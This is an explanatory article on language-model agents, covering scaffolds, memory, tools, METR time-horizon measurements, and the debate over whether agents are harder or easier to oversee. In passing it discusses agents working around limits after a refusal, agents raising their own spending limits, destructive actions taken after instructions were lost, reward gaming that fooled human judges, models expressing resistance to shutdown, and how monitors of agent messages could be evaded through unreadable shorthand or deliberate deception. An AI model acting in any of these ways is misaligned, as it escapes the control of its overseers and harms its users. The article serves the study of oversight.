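# Open-ended language-model agents: why memory, tools and goal loops make oversight harder, and whether slowing or inspecting the agent helps

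## How a language model becomes an agent that acts in the world

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run by a program that lets it choose and carry out actions to pursue a goal. This program, called a scaffold, gives the model the goal, tools, a memory and a loop that keeps it working until the job ends. Companies use such agents to write software, run experiments and fill in forms, sometimes for hours or days without stopping. Some researchers argue that the scaffold itself makes an agent harder to oversee than a chatbot, while others think an agent leaves more for people to read.

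### The parts of the scaffold

A bare language model takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Along the way, the model may write out its working, which researchers call its written reasoning or chain of thought. The model keeps no record of the exchange. It can't look up tomorrow's train times or book a venue, though it can give advice on booking one.

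A tool is anything the model can call to read or affect the world, such as a browser, a command line or a payment service. The scaffold adds a list of available tools to the model's input, with instructions for requesting each one. When the model writes a request, the scaffold runs the tool and adds the result to the input for the next step. Through these requests, the model can send emails or delete files even though it still produces only text.

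A second limit is how much text a model can read at once, which a long job exceeds. One scaffold built for the experiments in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) dropped the oldest actions when the text grew too long. An agent with persistent memory instead writes notes to a file or database outside the model and reads them in later steps or sessions. It can resume a job days later, and a fact from one task can affect how it does another months later.

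The last part is the goal loop. Without it, a person has to read each result and type the next request. With it, the scaffold sends every result straight back to the model and asks what to do next. Most agents follow some version of this cycle:

```
read the goal, the list of tools and the notes in memory
repeat:
    ask the model to reason and choose one action
    if the model answers "finished": report to the user and stop
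    if the action needs permission: ask a person, and skip it if they refuse
    carry out the action with the chosen tool
    add the action and its result to the text the model reads next
    save to memory whatever the model marks for keeping
```

The line about permission is optional. Designers choose which actions, if any, trigger a request for permission, called an approval prompt. The agent's trajectory is the whole sequence of reasoning, actions and results in one run.

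### One task, three turns

Suppose an organiser gives an agent the goal of booking a room in Leeds for a workshop of 30 people on 12 March, for at most £600. The goal does not mention wheelchairs, but the agent's memory already holds a note from an earlier event that two regular participants use them.

| Turn | What the agent does | What comes back | What it stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches a listings site for rooms free on 12 March | Two rooms: one at £450 with no details on access, one at £540 with a lift | Both rooms, with prices; "check access at the cheaper one" |
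| 2 | Opens the cheaper room's web page | The room is up a flight of stairs | "Cheaper room ruled out: stairs. Take the £540 room" |
| 3 | Asks the organiser's permission, then submits the booking form with a £100 deposit | A confirmation number and a cancellation deadline | The number, the deadline and the £440 still to pay |

On the next pass, the model receives the confirmation and outputs a message that the task is finished, and the scaffold stops. The organiser sees a booking at £540 and may wonder why the agent didn't choose the cheaper room. The explanation is in the second turn and in a note written before the task. If that note was out of date, the agent spent an extra £90 unnecessarily, but the final message would look the same.

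Agents that do tasks like this one are now ordinary products. OpenAI released a model in September 2026 whose announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives examples that include searching for an apartment, finding a paediatrician and arranging an appointment at a motor-vehicle office. OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

### Agents that set their own tasks

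The venue agent can choose its methods, but a person chose its task. Nobody fixes an open-ended agent's tasks and methods in advance, and it may set some of its own tasks. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built a small open-ended agent to see how far an off-the-shelf model would get. They put Qwen3-4B, a tiny model by current standards, in an ordinary loop of planning, acting and observing, and added a step before the loop in which the agent writes its own task. The agent proposes a task if the user hasn't supplied one, and may refine, modify or replace any task the user has supplied.

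The agent's only tools for making lasting changes were those for listing, reading and writing files. Its short-term memory recorded everything in the current run and was cleared afterwards. Its long-term memory was a file where it could save whatever it chose. Even these few tools gave the agent access to its own program's files, because it ran in the same folder. When the researchers told it to find the program that answers user queries and say what the next query would be, it searched the files, found the list of waiting queries and answered correctly.

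The agent was less impressive when it chose its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and several programs to recognise square numbers, all common exercises in the text that such models learn from. Sometimes it forgot to record that it had done a task and set itself the same one in the next run. Users could steer it towards more novel tasks, but only briefly, because it did not store their feedback. Nachkov and colleagues got the most varied tasks by encouraging it to record each task with the action and outcome.

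These are qualitative observations of one small model, so they are weak evidence of what a leading model would do in the same scaffold. But they do show how much an open-ended agent's conduct depends on what it writes down. The designers' standing instructions always limit how open-ended an agent can be, as Nachkov and colleagues point out, even when the instruction is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment".

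### From AutoGPT to tasks of a working week

The idea became widely known in spring 2023, within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Toran Bruce Richards, a game designer, published AutoGPT, a scaffold in which GPT-4 wrote a list of tasks, put them in order and worked through them using a web browser and an external memory. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, released a similar program called BabyAGI and had GPT-4 write its code. AutoGPT quickly rose to the top of GitHub, the site where programmers share their work, but it accomplished very little. It lost track of what it was doing, left jobs unfinished and got stuck in loops, so its users had to monitor it.

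Later in the year, Kinniment and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested how close agents were to surviving on their own by earning money, buying computing power, installing copies of themselves and adapting when a plan failed. They built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each one 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file system to retraining a language model to handle longer texts. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They made plausible plans and got many single steps right, but failed to recover when something went wrong. In a simulated phishing attack against a consenting volunteer, one agent took more than a hundred actions and began by researching a different person with the same name. The researchers concluded that these agents were far from self-sufficient, but warned that their tests could not rule out self-sufficiency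 in the next generation of models.

METR now tracks progress with the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also from METR, explains how it is calculated. Skilled people first do a set of timed software tasks. An agent then attempts each task six times, and the analysts fit a curve for its chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The curve is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where β sets how steeply it falls and h is the horizon, the task length at which the agent's chance of success is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty and doesn't directly measure how long the agent runs. When agents succeed, they typically finish several times faster than people, so a week of human work may take an agent a day or two, or less.

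GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. The Opus 4.6 estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tasks had become too easy to separate the best models. METR added longer tasks in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish work on the new tasks that takes a person about a working week, and that length doubles about every 3.6 months.

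The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a plausible systematic error in the human task times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculated that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

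A larger doubt is that METR's older tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, while real jobs are messier. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own use, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in OpenAI's own November figures, reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, its agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour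 research tasks without human help.

The estimates shrink further under a stricter standard. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style time horizons at 80% reliability with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and found the METR-style horizons 33 and 41 times longer. The exact ratios should be treated with some caution because those horizons were extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, not measured directly by METR, but the direction agrees with the other evidence here. The best agents succeed about half the time on clean, checkable software tasks that would take a person a working week. On real research work, the comparable figure is probably a few hours. This is only partly reassuring for anyone supervising an agent, because an agent that fails at a long task has still taken actions along the way.

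### Oversight, alignment and containment

Oversight is people's ability to test an agent beforehand, watch it at work and stop or correct it, and find out afterwards what it did. An organisation can be good at one of these and poor at another.

Oversight begins with testing before release. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before Anthropic released it in September 2026, and tried it on five tasks, mainly to judge whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at the company. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed it off. During use, oversight may mean a person who answers approval prompts, or a monitor, which is software, often another model, that reads an agent's activity and raises an alarm or pauses the agent. In the 2023 experiments, a person checked any action that would affect the outside world before the agent took it. Investigation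 afterwards relies on the record of the run. On METR's benchmark, for example, software and staff flag runs in which an agent may have gamed the scoring instead of doing the task, several people read the flagged runs, and METR corrects the scores.

Oversight differs from alignment, which is the degree to which what an agent tries to do matches what the people responsible for it want, and from containment, which means limiting what an agent can reach. All three were present in the phishing test. The researchers contained the agent by running it inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the real one, and redirecting its emails to themselves. A person provided oversight by following the run. The model had also learned in training to refuse unethical requests, and it refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions. Kinniment and colleagues overrode those refusals because they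 were measuring what the agent could do, regardless of its inclination.

In the case of the room in Leeds, the payment card's £600 limit contains the agent, and the approval prompt gives the organiser a moment of oversight. Neither settles whether the agent is looking for a room that suits the participants or for the quickest way to report that it has finished. Tests can leave that open too. According to the summary of the Opus 5.5 evaluation, METR did not attempt to assess the model's alignment.

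## The argument that memory, tools and goal loops weaken oversight

A model that only answers questions does harm only if somebody acts on the answer, and that person can read it first. Each part of the scaffold removes some of that protection. The argument that agents are harder to oversee has six premises:

1. Tools turn a model's mistakes into effects in the world, some of them irreversible.
2. The goal loop multiplies the steps an agent takes and lets it try another route after a refusal.
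3. Memory changes an agent's behaviour after testing, so the system that people tested is not the system in use.
4. An agent can misread a goal given in words, or lose it among the subgoals it sets itself.
5. Steps that are each acceptable can add up to an outcome that nobody would have approved.
6. Scaffolds are cheap to build, so a model's developer does not decide what agents people make from it.

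If these premises hold, an agent is harder for people to test, watch, stop and correct than the model inside it would be on its own. The premises mostly don't require the agent to have bad aims. Instrumental convergence is a separate argument about what agents would try to do, and it needs stronger assumptions.

### Two statements from 2023

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) set out to counter the view that developers fully control how their systems behave. They named four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination, rather than drawing a line between agents and other software. Underspecification is the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the degree to which it affects the world with no person in between. Goal-directedness means that it acts as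 if built to achieve a particular measurable objective. Long-term planning means that its decisions depend on one another or look far ahead.

Their example is a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers and writes the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic, and its user no longer chooses which papers count. A factory robot may run unattended for months and still have little agency in this sense, because it stays in the factory and affects only the product. The comparison helps test the six premises, since some of what people fear from agents is true of automation generally.

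Seth Herd wrote *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) when AutoGPT and BabyAGI were only weeks old. The essay hurriedly lists ten reasons for the claim in its title, and Herd reported being "suddenly unsure of everything in alignment". Herd expected a loop of setting subtasks, doing them and checking progress to make a model much more capable, because it added rough equivalents of human planning, reflection and memory for events. The first versions were error-prone, but BabyAGI had taken about three days to build, so Herd thought improvements would probably come easily too. Other programs already let GPT-4 use software tools after seeing a few dozen examples, or learn from its own failed attempts.

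Herd called this terrible news for anyone hoping for slow progress, and predicted an internet full of such agents within a year. Somebody had already made ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT with the goal of destroying humanity. It was too incompetent to get far, but Herd expected it to improve with every new model. Herd also expected that watching agents think would frighten the public and change its views. Since anyone could run an agent, and attack is easier than defence, Herd thought the world would eventually need very strong global monitoring, including breaking all encryption.

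The tenth reason was that important parts of alignment might be much easier than most researchers had thought, because these agents take their goals in English and reason about them in English, where people can read them. But Herd cautioned that readable goals don't settle which goals to give, that an agent may misread or lose track of its goals, and that its behaviour will shift if it keeps learning. Training might also produce objectives inside the model that never appear in the text.

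The one-year forecast was wrong. One commenter who had tried both programs found that they drifted off task even when writing blog posts from a list, and realised how much an ordinary chat depends on the user's constant corrections.

### Tools turn mistakes into effects

People can't unsend an agent's email the way they can delete a wrong sentence before anyone relies on it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 tests of agent safety and puts irreversibility first among the ways an agent's safety differs from a model's. The most common failure in using tools is supplying a wrong detail, such as the wrong recipient for an email or the wrong account for a transfer. In one of the older tests reviewed, even the safest agent had tool-related failures in 23.9% of cases. That figure is probably too high for current agents,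 but a careful, well-meaning agent can still make this kind of mistake.

Irreversible effects also undermine the usual means of correction. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to stop a high-risk system "in a safe state". Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal analysis of the Act, doubt that this is always possible. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once an agent has paid someone. For an emergency switch, somebody must specify in advance which events should trigger it, which is hard when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. This objection is strongest for automatic switches, because a person watching the agent can press a button without having listed the reasons beforehand.

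Any program with access to a bank account can make an irreversible payment. The difference with an agent is that nobody wrote down beforehand which payments it would make. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe five levels at which people hand over such decisions:

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
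| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | How to run a function, including its inputs | What functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

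Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, examined 14 values, including accuracy and truthfulness, and concluded that risks to people rise with the control they give up. They oppose building the most autonomous of their five levels of agent, which writes and runs its own code, because it can cause breaches its developers did not foresee. At the other four levels, developers control what code the agent can reach and can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. They prefer semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control. They acknowledge that others hope fully autonomous general AI would help with problems such as climate change and hunger, but answer that such a system should still leave people some control.

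The paper's ratings are reasoned judgments about products and earlier research, not measurements of harm. Its distinction between levels has also become harder to apply. Ordinary coding agents now write and run new code, which would put them at the top level of the table. But the paper also defines full autonomy as running such code "beyond predefined constraints", and a coding agent confined to a sealed-off computer doesn't meet that definition. On this reading, whether an agent writes code matters less than whether its constraints hold.

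### The loop multiplies steps and lets the agent retry

Suppose each step has a probability p of doing harm that nobody catches, and that the steps are independent. Over n steps, the probability of at least one such harm is 1 − (1 − p)^n, whether the steps are taken by an agent or a payroll program. If p is one in a thousand, that probability is about 1% for ten steps and 63% for a thousand.

Real steps aren't independent, so assuming that they are can understate or overstate the risk of failure. An early mistake may spoil everything after it, because later steps build on what the agent has already changed. But the agent also sees the results of its actions, so it may notice and repair a mistake. The agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested in 2023 were bad at this, and a more capable agent should be better. The goal loop therefore doesn't make every long run dangerous, but it does give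 a reviewer much more to check.

The effect of a refusal is more specific to agents. When a person refuses an action, the scaffold prompts the model for another. If the organiser in Leeds turns down the £540 room, a good agent looks for a different one. But if a website denies the agent access, or the payment card declines a deposit, the same persistence may lead it to look for a way around a limit that somebody set on purpose. A simple script would stop or repeat the same request. Finding another route takes a capable agent, so AutoGPT, which mostly got stuck, was safer in this respect. The agent also has to be slightly misaligned, though not hostile, in that it puts finishing the task ahead of respecting the limit.

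Speed makes both problems worse. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that effective oversight is hard when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, particularly when they direct other agents. Human attention is limited even at a slower pace. Mitchell and colleagues describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. No agent was involved, so the case supports human checks on automation in general. It also shows that such checks need time and a second source of information. An overseer may lack both when an agent acts in seconds and writes its own progress reports.

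Slowing an agent down to restore those conditions makes it less useful, because much of an agent's value to buyers comes from working without constant human attention. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that oversight can undermine that value.

### Memory changes the agent after its tests

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, usually stay the same while an agent is in use, but its notes change. If a model is tested in a scaffold with an empty memory, six months later it may be acting on hundreds of notes that no tester saw. In the Leeds example, a note about wheelchairs changed which room the agent booked. That change was an improvement, and this premise doesn't imply that memory usually makes an agent worse. But the earlier test can't show whether the notes have made the agent better or worse.

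Herd returned to the subject in 2025, comparing a model without memory to a person with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but never learns the job. Herd expected developers to add memory because employers will pay for agents that learn. But the same memory that stores useful lessons can also store worrying ones. An agent might remember that reports belong in a certain folder, but it might also come to believe that AI agents are a kind of person and remember that. This belief would change whom it tries to help, even if its instruction to be helpful to people stayed the same. Herd compared this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning where meat comes from.

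This was a forecast, because Herd knew of no agent at the time that directed its own long-term learning in the relevant way. Weaker forms can appear even in simple agents, such as the small one that Nachkov and colleagues built, which chose its tasks differently depending on its notes. Experiments have since tested memory and drift more directly.

Agents can also lose instructions from memory. When the text an agent reads grows too long, many scaffolds replace older parts with a summary, which is called compaction. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may silently drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". They cite real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions against their users' explicit wishes. Nobody had attacked these agents, and nothing suggests that they had hidden aims. Part of the remedy is to enforce such rules in the scaffold itself, for example by blocking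 every payment until a person approves it, so that they don't depend on a sentence in the model's instructions that a summary could remove.

This makes testing before release less informative, and it was already not very informative. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and compared the rankings using a measure that is 0 when rankings don't agree at all and 1 when they are identical. They got 0.10, which is no better than chance. Four benchmarks are too few to prove that the rankings are unrelated, and some disagreement is natural because the tests covered different risks. Still, if a good result on one test does so little to predict the result on another, it is a weak basis for predicting how the agent will behave after months of use.

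Gardhouse and colleagues see a similar gap in the law. They argue that the EU AI Act treats a system's risks as mostly settled when it goes on the market, although an agent's risks also depend on the tools and permissions people give it later. They want regulators to have ongoing visibility into how agents behave, instead of occasional reports.

### Goals in words can be misread or lost

Software has long pursued goals its designers did not intend. Chan and colleagues cite a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which left the track and circled endlessly to collect points. Stating goals in ordinary language avoids some of these errors, because a language model can interpret "race" as people usually mean it, but it introduces other ambiguities. Herd was alarmed to see someone propose "reducing suffering" as an agent's highest goal, because an agent could meet that goal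 literally by leaving nobody alive.

To avoid misunderstanding a short request, the agent could expand it into a detailed description, ask the user to correct it, and start only when the user is satisfied. Developers could then use complaints about misunderstood jobs to train it to ask better questions. This would probably prevent most everyday mistakes, but the agent still has to judge when a request is clear enough, and it can judge wrongly. For venue bookings, the remaining risk is about the same as with a human assistant. It matters more in tasks where one misunderstanding could do lasting damage before anyone complains.

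How an agent fails depends on how capable it is. AutoGPT often lost track of its goals, which was frustrating but mostly harmless. A stronger agent pursues its goal for longer, so if it has misread the goal, it gets further in the wrong direction.

Herd's other main essay of 2025 imagines an agent that questions the goal itself. Long tasks reward an agent for asking why it is doing something, because a subgoal may turn out to be useless. Nothing sharply separates a subgoal from the user's goal, which is also just text, labelled as coming first. The agent's deeper goals exist only as tendencies that training left in its weights, and neither the agent nor its developers can determine them exactly. An agent that reasoned about them for long enough might reach conclusions its training never covered. With memory, it could keep those conclusions and become harder to change. Herd thought that training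 against such reasoning, or monitoring for it, would probably only delay the problem.

One reader replied that reasoning about a goal is different from changing it, since people who ask why they get thirsty still get thirsty, and that training has very thoroughly shaped models to follow instructions. Herd answered with the example of hunger strikers, who still feel hungry but act on a goal they reasoned their way into, sometimes until they die. The example is a good answer to the claim that reasoning can't override a goal, but it doesn't show that this is likely in a language model. This is the most speculative part of the case against agents. In 2025 Herd had found no experiment that tested the question directly, only anecdotes about chatbots whose professed goals changed in long conversations.

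### Acceptable steps can add up

Suppose the Leeds agent can't tell which room will suit the group and asks to place a refundable £100 deposit on one. The organiser agrees. Over the next two days it makes the same request for five more rooms, and each time the organiser sees a small, refundable payment and agrees. Although no single approval was unreasonable, the agent has now tied up £600 and six rooms for one workshop.

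Mitchell and colleagues argue that operations which look safe one at a time can combine harmfully. Chan and colleagues add that studying one decision is unlikely to reveal the plan behind a series of them. One of their examples is a rent-setting program that, according to news reporting, may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. The program was ordinary software recommending ordinary-looking rents, so this kind of harm doesn't require a capable or misaligned agent, and committees can cause it too.

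An agent takes a longer series of steps, and fewer people see all of them. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. Claude found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but it also gave discounts whenever they pressed for them and repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost, and the business lost money. A later version did better at Anthropic, then lost more than $1,000 at *The Wall Street Journal*. A single discount can look like good service, and the loss shows up only in the accounts. The *Journal*'s machine also made more obvious errors, such as giving away a PlayStation 5 and ordering live fish, and an approval prompt would presumably have stopped both.

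### Anyone can build a scaffold

A company can test its model, write a policy for it and release it as a chatbot. Someone outside the company can then put it in a loop with a browser and a goal, as Richards did with AutoGPT. The maker of ChaosGPT only had to give AutoGPT a different goal.

The developer keeps some control if it runs the model on its own servers. Commenters on Herd's first essay noted that OpenAI could stop any AutoGPT agent by cutting off its access to GPT-4, if it could tell which user was responsible. No company can do this for a model whose weights anyone can download, such as the one Nachkov and colleagues used. So the premise is fully true only of downloadable models. It is also little help in judging how much harm a homemade agent could do, which depends on the model's ability.

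Even when every company involved is legitimate, responsibility for an agent is split among several of them. One company trains the model, another builds the scaffold, a third supplies the tools and a fourth deploys the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a problem of many hands, in which nobody sees the whole risk or is accountable for it. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design for human oversight, but it doesn't clearly oblige the businesses that use those systems to implement elaborate oversight measures. Independent toolmakers largely fall outside the Act's main categories. Other software also has complicated supply chains, but an agent's behaviour depends unusually heavily on how its parts combine, and the company that knows the model best may never see them together.

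### When an agent has reason to gain resources or avoid being stopped

Many goals give an agent reason to pursue the same few things, such as money, access to computers and not being switched off, because these things help achieve those goals. This is called instrumental convergence, an idea that Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed well before language-model agents existed. If it applies to an agent, that agent has a reason to resist oversight even though nobody gave it a harmful goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have instrumental reasons to seek power over people if the agents' objectives were flawed.

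An agent that cares only about its goal has a reason to try to gain resources or avoid being stopped when doing so gives it a better chance of reaching the goal than staying within its limits, even allowing for the risk that people notice and shut it down. For the room in Leeds, the agent is already almost certain to succeed within its limits, and a scandal over the payment card would only lower its chances. For a goal such as making sure that the organiser can always get a room, whatever happens, extra money and accounts keep being useful. Better oversight lowers the agent's chance of reaching its goal by exceeding its limits, so the strength of the reason depends partly on the people around the agent.

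In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith gives three conditions for an AI to rationally try to take over. First, it must be able to make plans and act on them. Second, its motivations must have the right structure, which includes caring about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful. Third, its overall incentives must favour the attempt, which must have a realistic chance of success from the AI's point of view. Carlsmith expects something close to the first two conditions by default and is less sure about the third. Smaller offences require much weaker conditions. For example, an agent might raise its own spending limit if it can plan a few steps ahead, has a task that is hard to finish within the limit and gives the limit little weight.

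Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that artificial agents are likely to seek power. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. If these challenges hold, the case has to rest on facts about particular agents, as it already does under Carlsmith's conditions. The early evidence was slight. Chan and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which more reinforcement learning (training that rewards desired outputs) made a language model more likely to express goals such as gaining wealth or persuading its operator not to shut it off, but they note that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

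### Pursuing a goal is different from maximising it

The classical arguments imagine an agent that ranks possible futures by a single measure and pursues the highest-ranked one without limit. Critics reply that a scaffold does neither. It stores a task description, prompts a model for the next step and stops when the model's output indicates that the task is finished. An instruction to buy stamps within the next minute gives an agent no time to benefit from gaining power, though an instruction to make sure that its owner never runs out of stamps might give it enough. More capability also doesn't always make behaviour more extreme. A faster computer lets the same agent get more done without changing how it interprets its instructions.

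This is a fair description of the venue agent and of most agents that companies sell for short, defined jobs. It fits less well when the task has no end, when memory carries a goal from one session to the next, or when the agent sets tasks for itself. Training may make the description even less accurate. Herd had once hoped that the scaffold would supply all the direction, so that the model itself would be largely goal-free and people could change its purpose by editing a sentence. By 2025 Herd had mostly given up this hope, because developers were training models to persist at long tasks, and that persistence ends up in the model's weights, where rewriting the scaffold's goal doesn't remove it.

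The critics' reply is mainly about how bad the worst outcome could be. An agent that never maximises anything can still send money to the wrong account, lose an instruction when its memory is compacted, or collect six deposits for one workshop.

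## The argument that such agents are easier to read

A scaffold extends what a model can do, but it also makes the model write things down. Anyone who opens the notes of the agent in Leeds can see within a minute that it ruled out the cheaper room because of the stairs. Herd had counted such readable notes as a reason for hope. Also in 2023, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in an essay for a competition on AI risk that language-model agents make people much less likely to lose control of advanced AI, because these agents keep their goals, beliefs and plans in plain language.

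### Beliefs and desires in a file

The main example is Smallville, a simulated town in which language-model agents play the residents. Each resident starts with a written backstory covering its job, relationships and goals. The scaffold records everything the resident observes in a running file, in English sentences. The file soon gets too long to use whole, so the model scores the memories for importance and picks the ones that matter at the moment. It also draws general conclusions from the memories, which it adds to the file. Each day the model writes a plan for the resident, which it can revise as things happen. One resident, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running in a local election and spent it asking neighbours for votes. By the end of the day, the whole town was discussing his chances.

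People can explain Moore's day as they would a human candidate's, by saying that he wanted to win, believed that talking to people would help, and planned accordingly. Philosophers call this everyday kind of explanation folk psychology. In Smallville, Moore's wants, beliefs and plans are sentences in a file, and they affect what he does because the program feeds them back to the model. The network that turns them into the next plan is still unreadable. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that human neurons are unreadable too, yet investigators can uncover discrimination in hiring by asking people to explain their decisions.

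### Three old problems and a plain-language remedy

The essay compares these agents with an older kind of AI, in which developers write a mathematical reward and train a network until it scores well. Three problems make the older systems hard to align.

Reward misspecification means that the reward doesn't capture what the developers want. One team wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. Another system, trained on human approval, was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover its arm between the ball and the camera, which made the people judging it think it had grasped the ball. A language agent's user can state the goal in words, such as "put the red Lego on the blue Lego", instead of writing a formula, and the model can already distinguish stacking a brick from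 flipping it.

Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is right, because a system may learn some other goal that also earned reward in training. In a game full of monsters, a program learned to collect apples and shields, and it went on collecting shields when moved to a world without monsters. Another program, rewarded for opening chests, learned to collect keys it had no use for. The same confusion of means and ends could lead an advanced system to seek power for its own sake. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a language agent will collect only as many keys as it has chests to open, because the model understands what keys are for. Its user can also settle ambiguities that training leaves open. A program that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze later had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and tended to go for the gem. A user could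 have told a language agent whether colour or shape mattered, which was not possible with that program.

The last problem is uninterpretability. In one match, the Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move that commentators thought was a mistake, but it proved pivotal to the program's victory. An AI that reasons so differently from people is hard to predict and might defeat them with a strategy they wouldn't recognise. But a language agent writes its plan in sentences before acting, so people can examine the plan and the reasons for it.

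These answers are good for the goal stored in the scaffold but weaker for the model. Developers also train the model with rewards, so it can learn to game them, as in the brick-flipping example. The essay treats the model mainly as a source of common sense. Since it was written, developers have trained models directly on long agent tasks, and the old problems have returned in the model, which is the part of the agent that nobody can read.

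### How much lower the risk would be

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quantify their argument, starting from Carlsmith's 2021 estimates. Those estimates assume that somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

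| Claim, assuming the claims above it | Carlsmith | Smaller reduction | Larger reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that doesn't seek power is much harder to build than AGI that does | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Some AGI meets situations in which it seeks power | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.325 |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
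| All four | about 10% | 1.9% | 0.05% |

Stating goals in words lowers the first two numbers. The third falls because readable plans make a dangerous agent easier to detect and disable, perhaps automatically and by a less capable AI. The essay presents both calculations as illustrations. One takes a "very substantial" reduction to be a half and a "moderate" one to be a quarter, while the other uses nine tenths and a half. This difference alone changes the result almost fortyfold, so neither calculation is much use as an estimate of the actual risk.

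The estimates also include a forecast that developers would build agents this way, because language agents would be more capable, easier to use and easier to explain to buyers. That forecast has held up well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini advised anyone who does invest in agents to choose this kind, but they didn't recommend making AI more agentic and accepted that it might be safer to build no agents at all.

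### Reading every message between model calls

*Aligned AI via monitoring objectives in AutoGPT-like systems* (Colognese, May 2023) proposes overseeing agents by reading their objectives. It assumes that a single call to a model, meaning one prompt and one response, can't successfully pursue an objective in the world. An agent has to act, look at the result and adjust, and each new call needs information about what the agent is trying to achieve. That information must pass through the channels that connect calls, memory and tools in the scaffold. These channels carry ordinary language by default, so an overseer, either a person or another model, can read all of them and shut the agent down if a bad objective appears.

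If the assumption is right, this oversight can fail in only two ways. The objective might never enter a channel, which Colognese thought unlikely, or it might enter in a form that the overseer doesn't recognise. The second failure could happen without any intent to deceive, because training the whole agent for better results might reward shorthand that people can't read. GPT-4 seemed able to compress a prompt into such text and expand it again later.

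An agent could also deceive its overseer deliberately, although this is difficult for an agent made of many separate model calls. If one call produces a deceptive plan, the next call starts without it. The first call would have to write a prompt that gives the next one the same hidden aim but still looks harmless to the overseer. Colognese compared this to an alignment problem that the misaligned system has to solve for itself. The argument doesn't hold if the model is deceptive in every call, but Colognese hoped tests would detect this before release.

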